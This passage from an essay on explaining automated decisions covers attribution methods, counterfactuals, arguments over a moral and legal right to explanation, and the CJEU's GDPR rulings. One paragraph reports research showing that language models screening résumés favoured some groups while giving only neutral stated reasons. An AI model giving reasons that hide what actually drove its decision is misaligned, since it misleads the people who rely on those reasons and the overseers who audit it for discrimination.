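Income: ½ × (0.35 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.225

Late payments: ½ × (0.40 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.35) = 0.275

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between Dana's risk and the average. The lender could therefore tell her that late payments mattered somewhat more than income.

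This summary leaves out how the facts combine. Learning Dana's income alone adds 0.15 and learning her late payments alone adds 0.20, which would bring her risk to only 0.55. The other 0.15 comes from the model treating late payments as a worse sign in someone with a low income. The Shapley formula splits that 0.15 equally between the two facts, so Dana can't tell from the summary that they interact.

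Another method, LIME, approximates how a black-box model treats files similar to one applicant's. It runs the model on altered versions of Dana's file and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions most like the original. The lender then reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's file that would have led to a different decision. Rudin gives the example of telling an applicant that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. In symbols, if *x* is Dana's file and *f* the model, the lender looks for the file *x*′ that

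minimizes *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ 0.20

where *d* measures the size of the change. Counterfactual fairness is a different idea, which concerns what would have happened if the applicant's race or sex had been different.

Suppose the black box predicts these risks:

| Income | No late payments | 1 late payment | 2 late payments | 3 late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
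| $40,000 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| $50,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| $70,000 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Dana starts in the top right corner. The lender would have approved her with an income of $40,000 and no late payments, $50,000 and one late payment, or $70,000 and two. Which change is smallest depends on how much income counts as equal to one late payment. At $5,000 per late payment, the first change is smallest, equivalent to $25,000 of income. At $15,000, the second is smallest, and at $25,000, the third is. The model doesn't determine this amount, so someone at the lender has to choose it.

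The number of possible changes grows quickly when a model uses dozens of facts, and some changes are useless to the applicant. Dana can't undo a late payment, though she can wait a year for it to drop out of the count, and nobody can act on being told they would have qualified if they were ten years older. A developer can exclude impossible changes, but the lender won't always know what is possible. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person because of facts outside the database. For example, Dana may be about to get a promotion while another applicant with the same file is about to retire.

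The table also shows why an attribution is a poor guide to action. Late payments have the larger Shapley value, so Dana might decide to pay every bill on time for a year. With no late payments and the same income, her risk would be 0.30, and the lender would refuse her again.

Counterfactuals have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can check them by running the altered file. They are therefore true of the model by construction, as long as the lender doesn't retrain it before the applicant returns. But each describes the effect of only one change, and a lender with many true counterfactuals to choose from can give Dana the one it finds least embarrassing.

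### Whether attributions can be trusted

Attributions are harder to check because people disagree about what a correct one would be. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count toward refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

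Krishna and colleagues then measured such conflicts on four datasets. One of their measures is the proportion of the most important facts that two explanations have in common, so two lists of three facts with two in common score 2/3. They found frequent disagreement across different types of model. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

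Even a single method can give different answers about the same applicant. Shapley values depend on which people's files are used to fill in the facts treated as unknown. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a declined applicant whose leading reason changed when the researchers compared the applicant with approved people who had more similar payment histories. Heavy use of revolving credit, such as credit cards, then became the largest factor, although the file and the model were the same. Neither answer is wrong, because each is based on a different comparison group. An applicant who receives only one won't know that the lender had a choice.

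Retraining a model can change how SHAP ranks its features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated. If a lender trains the model 20 times on the same data with different random starting points, each may rank first about half the time.

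They also prove that when facts are correlated in this way, no ranking method can be faithful to each model, stable when the lender retrains it, and complete (able to rank every pair of facts). Suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt. A faithful ranking must change between the two models, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. A method that declares a tie is not complete. Averaging over at least 25 models makes reversals rare, but it produces ties and no longer describes the model that refused Dana.

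This instability doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes any particular model. If the lender's model relies on income because of a random starting point, an explanation that cites income is still accurate. Dana's complaint should then be about the arbitrary choice of model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a more serious problem, because it affects a single fixed model. Their theorem covers methods that are complete in a different sense, in that the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average. The methods must also be linear, so that if a model just adds up separate effects, each fact gets the contribution it would have had alone. SHAP meets both conditions. They prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using such attributions to infer how the prediction would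 respond to a change in one fact is not guaranteed to work better than guessing.

An attribution that compares an applicant with the average applicant does not show how a small change in an input would affect the applicant's risk. Suppose two models use only income, and both give Dana a risk of 0.70 and the average applicant a risk of 0.20, so income gets an attribution of 0.50 in both. If Dana earned $2,000 more, the first model would lower her risk to 0.60, but the second would raise it to 0.75 and lower it only at higher incomes.

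The theorem concerns the worst case rather than typical models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at finding which direction of change would help and at finding which facts the model was sensitive to. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the applicant, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though nobody could predict when.

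Linear models don't have this problem, which is another point in favor of scorecards. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered files and observing how its output changes. In one calculation with ten facts, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the model was sensitive to small changes, without false alarms. A lender can easily run that many tests, but an applicant without access to the model cannot run any.

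Another common test replaces the facts ranked most important in an explanation with average values, one after another, and checks how steadily the prediction weakens. Eisenberg and colleagues applied it to several explanation methods for a single predictor. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline, SHAP scored 0.38 and LIME 0.45. But the predictor's own coefficients, which produced its predictions, scored only 0.47. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

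### Explanation or rationalization

Babic and Cohen think the trouble with post hoc explanations goes deeper than inaccuracy. They call such explanations "insincere by design", and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain a decision, one must give the reasons that actually produced it.
2. A method such as LIME builds a second model that gives the same result for this applicant, without following the first model's calculation.
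3. Many different second models would give the same result.
4. So the method provides reasons that could have produced the decision, and not the reasons that did.

An explanation that only approximates a model can mislead applicants, as in the example of an imaginary law school that admits students based on test scores and college grades. A linear model makes 9 mistakes in 150 cases and a neural network makes 6, so the school uses the network. It explains the network's decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary. The line is accurate for average applicants, but an applicant with a very high test score of 175 would conclude from it that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4.

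LIME fits a new line for each applicant, and that line is meant to be accurate only for similar applicants. A defender of LIME could therefore say that the school misused it, but Babic and Cohen reply that this makes the problem worse. A man whose date rejects him for being under six feet tall will feel deceived if he later learns that the same person is dating someone who is 5 feet 8. Likewise, a rule that applies to one applicant but not to the next is not the rule the school used.

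The reply is too strong, because an explanation can be accurate for one applicant without holding for others. If the black box really does give late payments more weight for people on low incomes, explanations for different applicants should differ. It is fair to call a local approximation a rationalization when the lender presents it as the rule it applied, or when Dana uses it to plan a large change. Calling these outputs summaries of predictions instead of explanations, as Rudin suggests, would prevent some of that confusion.

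The argument also applies less well to counterfactuals, because the lender tests them on the original model and doesn't need a second model. Exact Shapley values are also computed from the original model's outputs, but they summarize those outputs in a way that people easily misread.

Language models raise the question of faithfulness in a new form because they can write fluent reasons for their answers. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu doubt that anyone can extract the principal factors behind such a model's output. Researchers can still test the stated reasons by changing one fact in the prompt. If changing the name on a résumé changes the model's answer, but the stated reasons include only experience, then they omit the name's effect.

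In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models that favored Black and female candidates gave only neutral reasons for their decisions. An employer therefore can't rule out discrimination by reading a model's reasons, even when they sound sensible. The stated reasons, such as experience, may still have affected the decisions. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the experience and see whether the decision changed.

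### Using explanations to notice discrimination

An interpretable model makes some kinds of discrimination easy to see. Anyone who reads Rudin's three rules will notice that, among 19-year-olds with no criminal record, they flag men but not women. People can then argue about whether that is justified.

Post hoc explanations can also expose crude faults. Rudin describes a medical neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. She concedes that even an explanation method for black boxes would have revealed the fault.

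Proxies are harder to detect. The lender described earlier gave applicants from mostly White North a risk of 0.1 and those from mostly Black South a risk of 0.3. The average is 0.2, so neighborhood has a Shapley value of 0.1 for every applicant in South, whether Black or White. Race has a value of zero because the model never uses it. The explanation is accurate, but an auditor could read hundreds like it without learning that the lender refuses Black applicants four times as often as White ones. The auditor has to compare the two groups' refusal rates to find that out.

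Caraker and colleagues prove that ranking facts by importance is also an unreliable way to audit for proxy discrimination when the facts are correlated. An auditor might, for example, treat a high ranking for neighborhood as a sign of proxy discrimination. If neighborhood and income are correlated and matter about equally, retraining the model may reverse their order and change the auditor's conclusion.

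An explanation can also create a false impression of discrimination. Rudin criticizes ProPublica for fitting a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race and then treating COMPAS as if it relied on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that includes race can imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS never uses race. This criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which required no assumptions about how COMPAS works.

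People may not notice a problem even when an explanation contains the evidence. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. They also cite a study by Kaur and others, which found that data scientists did not understand the leading explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults. Both studies concern mistakes in general, so they are only indirect evidence about discrimination. But a biased decision often looks reasonable on its own, which should make it harder to spot than an ordinary error.

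Developers can make post hoc explanations that hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. A regulator who suspects discrimination therefore has good reason to ask for the model itself, or at least for a way to run it on files the regulator chooses.

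## Whether people are owed an explanation

A regulator may be able to run a lender's model on test files, but the people it scores usually cannot. In 2009, Washington, D.C. adopted IMPACT, a model for evaluating public school teachers, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept it secret, so dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

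In *The right to explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever local law requires.

### The argument from informed self-advocacy

Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
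3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, because they do so better than the alternatives.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. If a limit on decision-makers is necessary to protect a weighty interest from a threat, and its cost is tolerable, people have a right to it.
6. So people in such institutions have a right to explanation.

Informed self-advocacy means being able to represent one's interests, adapt to rules and contest mistakes. A teacher in Washington might want to object to a proposed rating system, change her teaching to meet the standard, or show that the city had credited her with another teacher's students. She can't do any of these well without knowing how the ratings work.

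The interest is important in hierarchical institutions because the people in charge have authority and knowledge that others lack, and they can misuse both. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that control goods people can hardly do without, such as jobs. Her argument also applies to decisions made without computers, as in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, where officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge.

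The general view of rights comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, a burden is tolerable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it, so the burdens on lenders and employers count as well as the benefits to applicants.

Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people object to a bad rule or notice that someone has misapplied it. A rule-based causal explanation gives the rule and describes what generally causes the outcome it rewards, which helps people plan. For example, a lender could tell Dana, the applicant with three late payments, that it counts late payments because they often come before a default. It could also tell her that people in her position tend to repay more reliably once they reduce their debts.

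Neither explanation describes how the model calculated Dana's score, so the proposal depends less on the accuracy of methods such as SHAP than it might seem. The stated rule still has to roughly match the one the model follows.

People should also have free help from experts and advocates. When Indiana tested automated decisions about welfare, applicants received denials for "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who hears from many applicants can also notice patterns that no single applicant would see.

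### Whether explanations are necessary

Sometimes a person has enough evidence to challenge a decision without being given an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. No employer told him why, but he learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint.

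Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. A woman who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score may not realize that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure. She needs to know the employer's reason before she can dispute it. But the Behm case supports giving applicants expert help at least as much as giving them explanations, since his father's legal knowledge set Kyle apart from other applicants.

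Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject more generally the premise that explanations are necessary. They argue that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from explanations. For instance, a bank might let applicants inspect and correct their files without explaining its scores. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

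It is hard to know how rare these cases are, because people who receive no explanation often can't tell that anything went wrong. A safeguard can also be worth having even if few people need it. Most evidence that prosecutors present may be accurate, but defendants still have good reason to insist on seeing it.

*What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes what can happen when people lack even basic information about a decision. In 2015, an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. Her building's manager used CrimSAFE, an automated screening tool, which reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details. Mikhail had no criminal convictions. The manager turned him down, and Arroyo could not contest the accusation because neither she nor the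 manager knew what it was.

An Arkansas woman in the same chapter lost a job at the Red Cross because a screening company confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. She at least knew what she had to disprove, but the company refused to correct the source of the mistake, and she found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. Both women needed accurate records and a quick way to correct them more than they needed an explanation of an algorithm.

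*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) also criticizes relying on individuals. It points out that few people use their existing rights to see the data companies hold about them, that an explanation may not reveal a biased design, and that it often arrives too late, as when a teacher learns the reason for her dismissal only after losing her job. Vredenburgh's free advocates would lighten the burden on individuals. She accepts that an explanation is of little use without an appeals process, and she defends the right to an explanation as one part of a package.

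### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the explanations people want are available. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a short loan history decided the outcome. To judge whether this is fair, the applicant also needs to know why loan history counts. A long history might show that someone handles credit responsibly, or only that they are well-off. But an automated system has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained.

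Taylor suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favors the rich, people can object without finding out how it does so. She also warns that taking the case for explanations seriously would mean demanding far more openness from institutions than anyone ever demanded from bank managers.

Vredenburgh wants the institution, rather than its software, to give reasons. A lender that decided to count loan history can explain why. If a lender instead lets a model choose among thousands of facts and can't say why any of them should matter, the applicant learns something important about how the lender treats people.

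Outcomes are also poor evidence about individual mistakes. If a lender attaches a stranger's debt to 20 of its 10,000 files, this adds at most 0.2 percentage points to its error rate. An auditor will probably miss it, but each of the 20 applicants could spot the mistake in an explanation that mentioned the debt. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's ability to pursue their goals.

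Even someone who cares only about outcomes may have a reason to want explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that critics look at a model's accuracy when they should look at the decisions people make with it. In one study he cites, participants trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a model that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they usually kept their original answer. In another study, 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Those given a model with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75%, apparently because they made less effort.

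These studies show that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman himself says current explanations typically fall short of what reviewers need. A critic could also conclude that the institution should remove the human reviewer.

Buijsman therefore also relies on procedural arguments based on self-advocacy, legitimacy and autonomy, which apply even if an opaque system produces better results. He concludes that institutions should avoid using AI to make decisions that people merely check. They can still use opaque AI in other roles, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. For example, a lender might use an opaque model to find files that probably contain errors, then have loan officers decide under a published rule.

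This compromise is less technically demanding, because the lender has to explain its decision and not its model. But the model can still influence who gets a loan. If it sends Dana's file for extra checks and an officer finds a late payment that nobody would have noticed in another file, the officer's explanation will be true but will leave out the model's role.

### Justification before explanation

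Babic and colleagues think the debate overemphasizes explanation. If a model predicts when a patient will die, explaining its calculation won't settle whether a doctor should tell the patient. If a model allocates donated organs, the main question is whether the distribution is fair. They propose that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and its users can justify the benefits and harms it is likely to produce.

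People already trust some things without fully understanding how they work. Scientists still don't fully know how acetaminophen relieves pain, so patients rely on clinical trials and regulators. Understanding a system can also reduce trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent organ allocation formula that lowers a patient's chances of getting an organ if the patient drives a red sports car.

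The disagreement with Vredenburgh is smaller than it first appears, because her normative explanations also give reasons in favor of a rule rather than the motives of whoever applied it. But she wants institutions to give those reasons to the people affected and to help them plan. Hearing that the lender's system is justified overall tells Dana very little about how to get a loan.

The comparison with medicine also doesn't quite fit, because a patient can usually tell whether a painkiller worked, while someone refused a loan can't tell whether the model was wrong about them.

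Babic and colleagues also compare justification to an appeal in an American federal court. The appeals judge checks only whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover the trial judge's true motives. But this works only if the trial judge has stated reasons that the losing side can read and challenge. Appeals judges also normally accept the trial court's findings of fact, while Arroyo's complaint was that the facts were wrong.

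### What explanations cost

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about the cost of explaining decisions. A simple explanation may leave out too much to be useful, while one that is both detailed and easy to follow may have to be tailored to each person, at great expense. She answers that decision-makers owe people only a high-level description of their rules, and that experts can help people apply it to their own cases free of charge.

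An Australian program for recovering welfare overpayments shows how useful a general description can be. The program spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would assume she earned $1,000 every fortnight and send her a notice of debt. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could challenge such notices without a detailed explanation of their own case.

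That method was unusually easy to describe. When a method can be described only very abstractly and somewhat inaccurately, Vredenburgh makes the requirement depend on what is at stake. If a decision could impose a serious harm or deny an entitlement, institutions should not use a process so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If the decision distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as people compete on a roughly equal footing.

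In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring explanations often has greater drawbacks than Vredenburgh assumes. An explanation can support self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when a decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and can't set them in advance. They find the same conflict in human decisions and in AI systems.

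A driving examiner can mark candidates against a fixed list, but a company hiring its first head of research may not know what it needs until it meets the candidates. If it has to give reasons that outsiders can check, it may favor years of experience over originality, which is harder to document. Suppose 80 of every 100 hires would succeed without this requirement, but only 70 would with it. Employers would then make ten fewer good hires per 100, and some excellent candidates would be turned down.

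Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to detailed explanations. They think institutions sometimes owe such explanations for reasons of legality, fairness and trust.

Vredenburgh can reply that she asks for a general description, not a complete one. This helps when there is a rule to describe, but a company that is still working out its criteria may not have one. The objection is therefore a good one for some kinds of hiring, but it is much weaker in lending, where the lender knows which outcome it cares about and simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones. It is weaker still in criminal law, which is supposed to set its standards before anyone breaks them.

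### Whether people would game the score

People may also use an explanation to raise their score without becoming better candidates. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists this among the main objections to full transparency, along with the loss of privacy and competitive advantage.

Suppose a lender notices that 10% of people who apply during office hours default, compared with 30% of those who apply at other times. It has 500 applicants in each group and approves only those who apply during office hours. If it earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, its expected profit is $250,000. If it publishes the rule and 400 of the other applicants switch to office hours without becoming more likely to repay, its expected profit falls to $50,000. It will soon drop the rule, which no longer separates good borrowers from bad ones.

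In a footnote, *The Right to Explanation* gives an answer much like Rudin's: causal explanations encourage people to develop traits that actually cause the desired outcome. But the right also covers the rule itself, and stating it would reveal that the lender rewards daytime applications.

Still, the risk that people will game a rule is sometimes a reason to reject the rule, as well as a reason not to disclose it. For example, a person who works long shifts could reasonably ask a lender why the time of an application should matter, and the lender would have no good answer. Secrecy also doesn't prevent all gaming, since people with money or contacts may learn the rule anyway.

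*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes a partial solution, giving people counterfactual explanations while keeping the model secret. This makes the whole formula harder to copy. But an applicant who learns that applying at noon would have changed the decision can still exploit that fact, and a large group of applicants could piece together much of the rule.

The case for secrecy is strongest when an institution is looking for deliberate deception. If a tax authority announced that it never audits deductions below $500, dishonest taxpayers would claim $499. The authority could keep the threshold secret and still tell the people it audits what it found.

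### Trust, consideration and public rules

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to explanation on informed consent, an alternative to self-advocacy. When people agree to let a company use their data, neither side can predict everything an algorithm will do with it. Kim and Routledge argue that such consent is incomplete unless the company gives people a reason to trust it, and that being ready to explain itself afterwards is uniquely suited to giving them that reason.

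Some writers defend two rights to an explanation. People whom an algorithm has harmed or wronged may demand an explanation of what happened, partly because they need to know who must put it right and because a sincere apology includes one. Other users may ask for an update on how a company has used their data, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company.

Kim and Routledge's main example is Jamie Hansson, whose husband received an Apple Card credit limit twenty times hers. The couple filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher. Apple's customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, said it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think she was entitled to know which facts produced the difference.

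An independent audit might also give customers a reason to trust a company, so explanations are probably not uniquely suited to building that trust. Kim and Routledge's argument for a right to an explanation also depends on consent, and they acknowledge that the right loses much of its basis when an institution doesn't need consent. Their argument therefore gives defendants little claim to an explanation, because a court doesn't need their consent to sentence them.

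In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl focus on how decision-makers should think, and hold that they owe due consideration to the people they judge. Suppose a lender refuses Dana a loan after its model lowers her score because of the browser she used. If the lender can't find this out, it can't know whether it refused her for a relevant reason. This is a good argument for making the lender understand its model, but it only indirectly supports a right to an explanation, because the lender could consider Dana's application properly and still refuse her without giving reasons.

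Rubel and colleagues base the claim to an explanation on autonomy, which they think includes being able to understand one's situation as well as change it. This explains why Arroyo still had a complaint after it was too late for an explanation to help her son. They think other considerations can outweigh this claim.

According to Taylor, Seth Lazar bases the case for explanations on the public's need to check that institutions are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. A report to a legislature or an auditor might meet that need without giving every applicant a personal explanation.

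In criminal law, Jorgensen's demand for predictable rules also supports an argument from publicity, which requires the state to publish its rules in advance. Most arguments for explanation require less than this. Vredenburgh similarly says that punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to follow the rules. If a secret formula adds six months to a sentence because the defendant moved house often, an explanation afterwards is too late, because the defendant could not have known that moving would count.

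### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Loan officers and judges don't always explain their decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that supports part of this. Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

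Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in this way:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

Hill attacks the second premise. An obvious objection to this attack is that people and machines may both be too opaque. If none of a bank's loan officers could explain any refusal, applicants would have good reason to complain, and they would still have it if the bank replaced the officers with an equally opaque model.

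In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. They can accept that human minds are opaque, but they disagree with Zerilli and colleagues about whether the kind of explanation people accept from each other, based on ordinary reasons, is always enough when a machine makes the decision.

There are at least two reasons to think that automated decisions shouldn't be held to the same standard of explanation as human ones. First, when a loan officer says she refused Dana because of late payments, she comes under pressure to treat the next applicant with late payments the same way, and her colleagues can hold her to it. A reason that a separate program generates afterwards doesn't constrain the model's later decisions in this way. Second, a lender can easily test a model on thousands of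 altered files, which nobody can do with a loan officer, and any fault the lender finds may affect every applicant.

These differences justify more testing of machines, but they don't show that Dana should receive a more detailed explanation when a model decides than when a person does. In either case, she needs to know the rule, the reason for it and how to correct a mistake. Zerilli and colleagues are also right that too strict a standard could do harm if it led a bank to replace an accurate model with officers who make more mistakes and explain themselves no better.

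### Credit, hiring and sentencing

The strength of a person's claim to an explanation also depends on the decision. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025), a driver caught by a red-light camera needs only a short description of what happened, and explanations may be a luxury when little is at stake. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, examine the common idea that high stakes create the right to an explanation. High stakes alone don't seem to be enough. A lottery for a place at a good school may change a child's life, but once parents know the draw was fair, there is nothing more to explain about why their child lost.

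An explanation can often help a refused loan applicant correct a false record or reduce their debts before applying again. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement and thinks lenders should explain every refusal. The claim to an explanation is stronger in a society where poorer people need loans to get an education. It is weaker where lenders use several different scoring models, because one mistaken score then matters less.

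One job rejection usually matters less than a refused loan, and an explanation may be less useful. If 300 people apply for one position, most of those rejected may have done nothing wrong, and the next employer may want something different. Vredenburgh therefore thinks it can be enough for employers to explain their methods only when there is evidence of discrimination, such as a large gap in hiring rates. But this assumes that employers decide separately. If one vendor's software screens applicants for hundreds of companies, its score can affect a person's prospects as much as a credit score does, and the vendor should have to explain it in the same way.

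The claim to an explanation is strongest in sentencing, because the state is taking away defendants' liberty and they can't take their case to another court system. An explanation may not help a defendant plan, since nobody can change their age or past convictions, but it can reveal a false record or an unacceptable rule. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) accordingly bases rights to explanation in court on the value of being able to contest a decision.

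If a judge would have passed the same sentence without a risk score, a court could fairly answer that the judge gave reasons and that the score was only one consideration. But if the score added six months, the judge's other reasons don't explain those months, and the defendant can't challenge them without knowing how the score works. Concerns about accuracy and gaming are also weak grounds for secrecy here. Simple published rules predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS does, and although a defendant might lie about having criminal friends, the most obvious way to lower the score is to stay out of trouble.

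## What the law requires decision-makers to disclose

Rejected credit applicants have clearer legal rights to an explanation than criminal defendants do, though defendants may have the strongest moral claim to one. Legal rules are also a useful test of the arguments for explanation, because institutions must be able to produce what the rules require, and courts must decide whether it is good enough.

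### Automated decisions under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

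None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 mentions one, and it is part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the articles but isn't binding by itself. Scholars therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

The first ruling on Article 22 concerned which company makes the decision when a lender buys its scores from someone else. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that giving someone a score can itself be a decision, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. This applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Without this rule, the agency could deny making any decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score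 was calculated.

By the same reasoning, a software vendor that scores job applicants in Europe could owe those applicants information if employers rely heavily on its scores. But if a loan officer seriously considers each file and treats the score as one fact among several, these rights may not apply.

### A phone contract in Vienna

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU described what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. To explain the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

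An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told CK enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When she challenged the city, a second court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the facts the company had used about her (such as her address, date of birth and sex), the value it gave each one, and the mathematical formula. The expert also wanted her to see other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had described its method truthfully.

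The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a form that person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough by itself, because few people could follow them. A company can't avoid this duty by saying its model is too complicated.

The court suggested that, for a credit score, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender could tell Dana that it would have approved her with an income of $50,000 and one late payment. She could use this to plan, or to see whether correcting a false record of late payments would change the decision.

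A counterfactual would not tell Dana why late payments should matter, so it falls short of what Vredenburgh's argument from informed self-advocacy requires. The court limited a company's freedom to choose the least embarrassing counterfactual by requiring that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The words "actually applied" are also a problem for methods such as LIME, because these methods describe a simplified copy of the model. The court did not discuss any particular method.

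The court treated the explanation as a means of helping people contest a decision, since they can hardly do so without knowing the reasons for it. Its ruling therefore supports contesting a decision more directly than planning for the next one. Contesting a decision can be slow. In CK's dispute over a phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favor and the CJEU's judgment.

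Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception. This weakens the argument that companies must choose between secrecy and accountability, because someone independent could check whether the explanation CK received was true, even though she might never see the formula.

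### Article 86 of the AI Act

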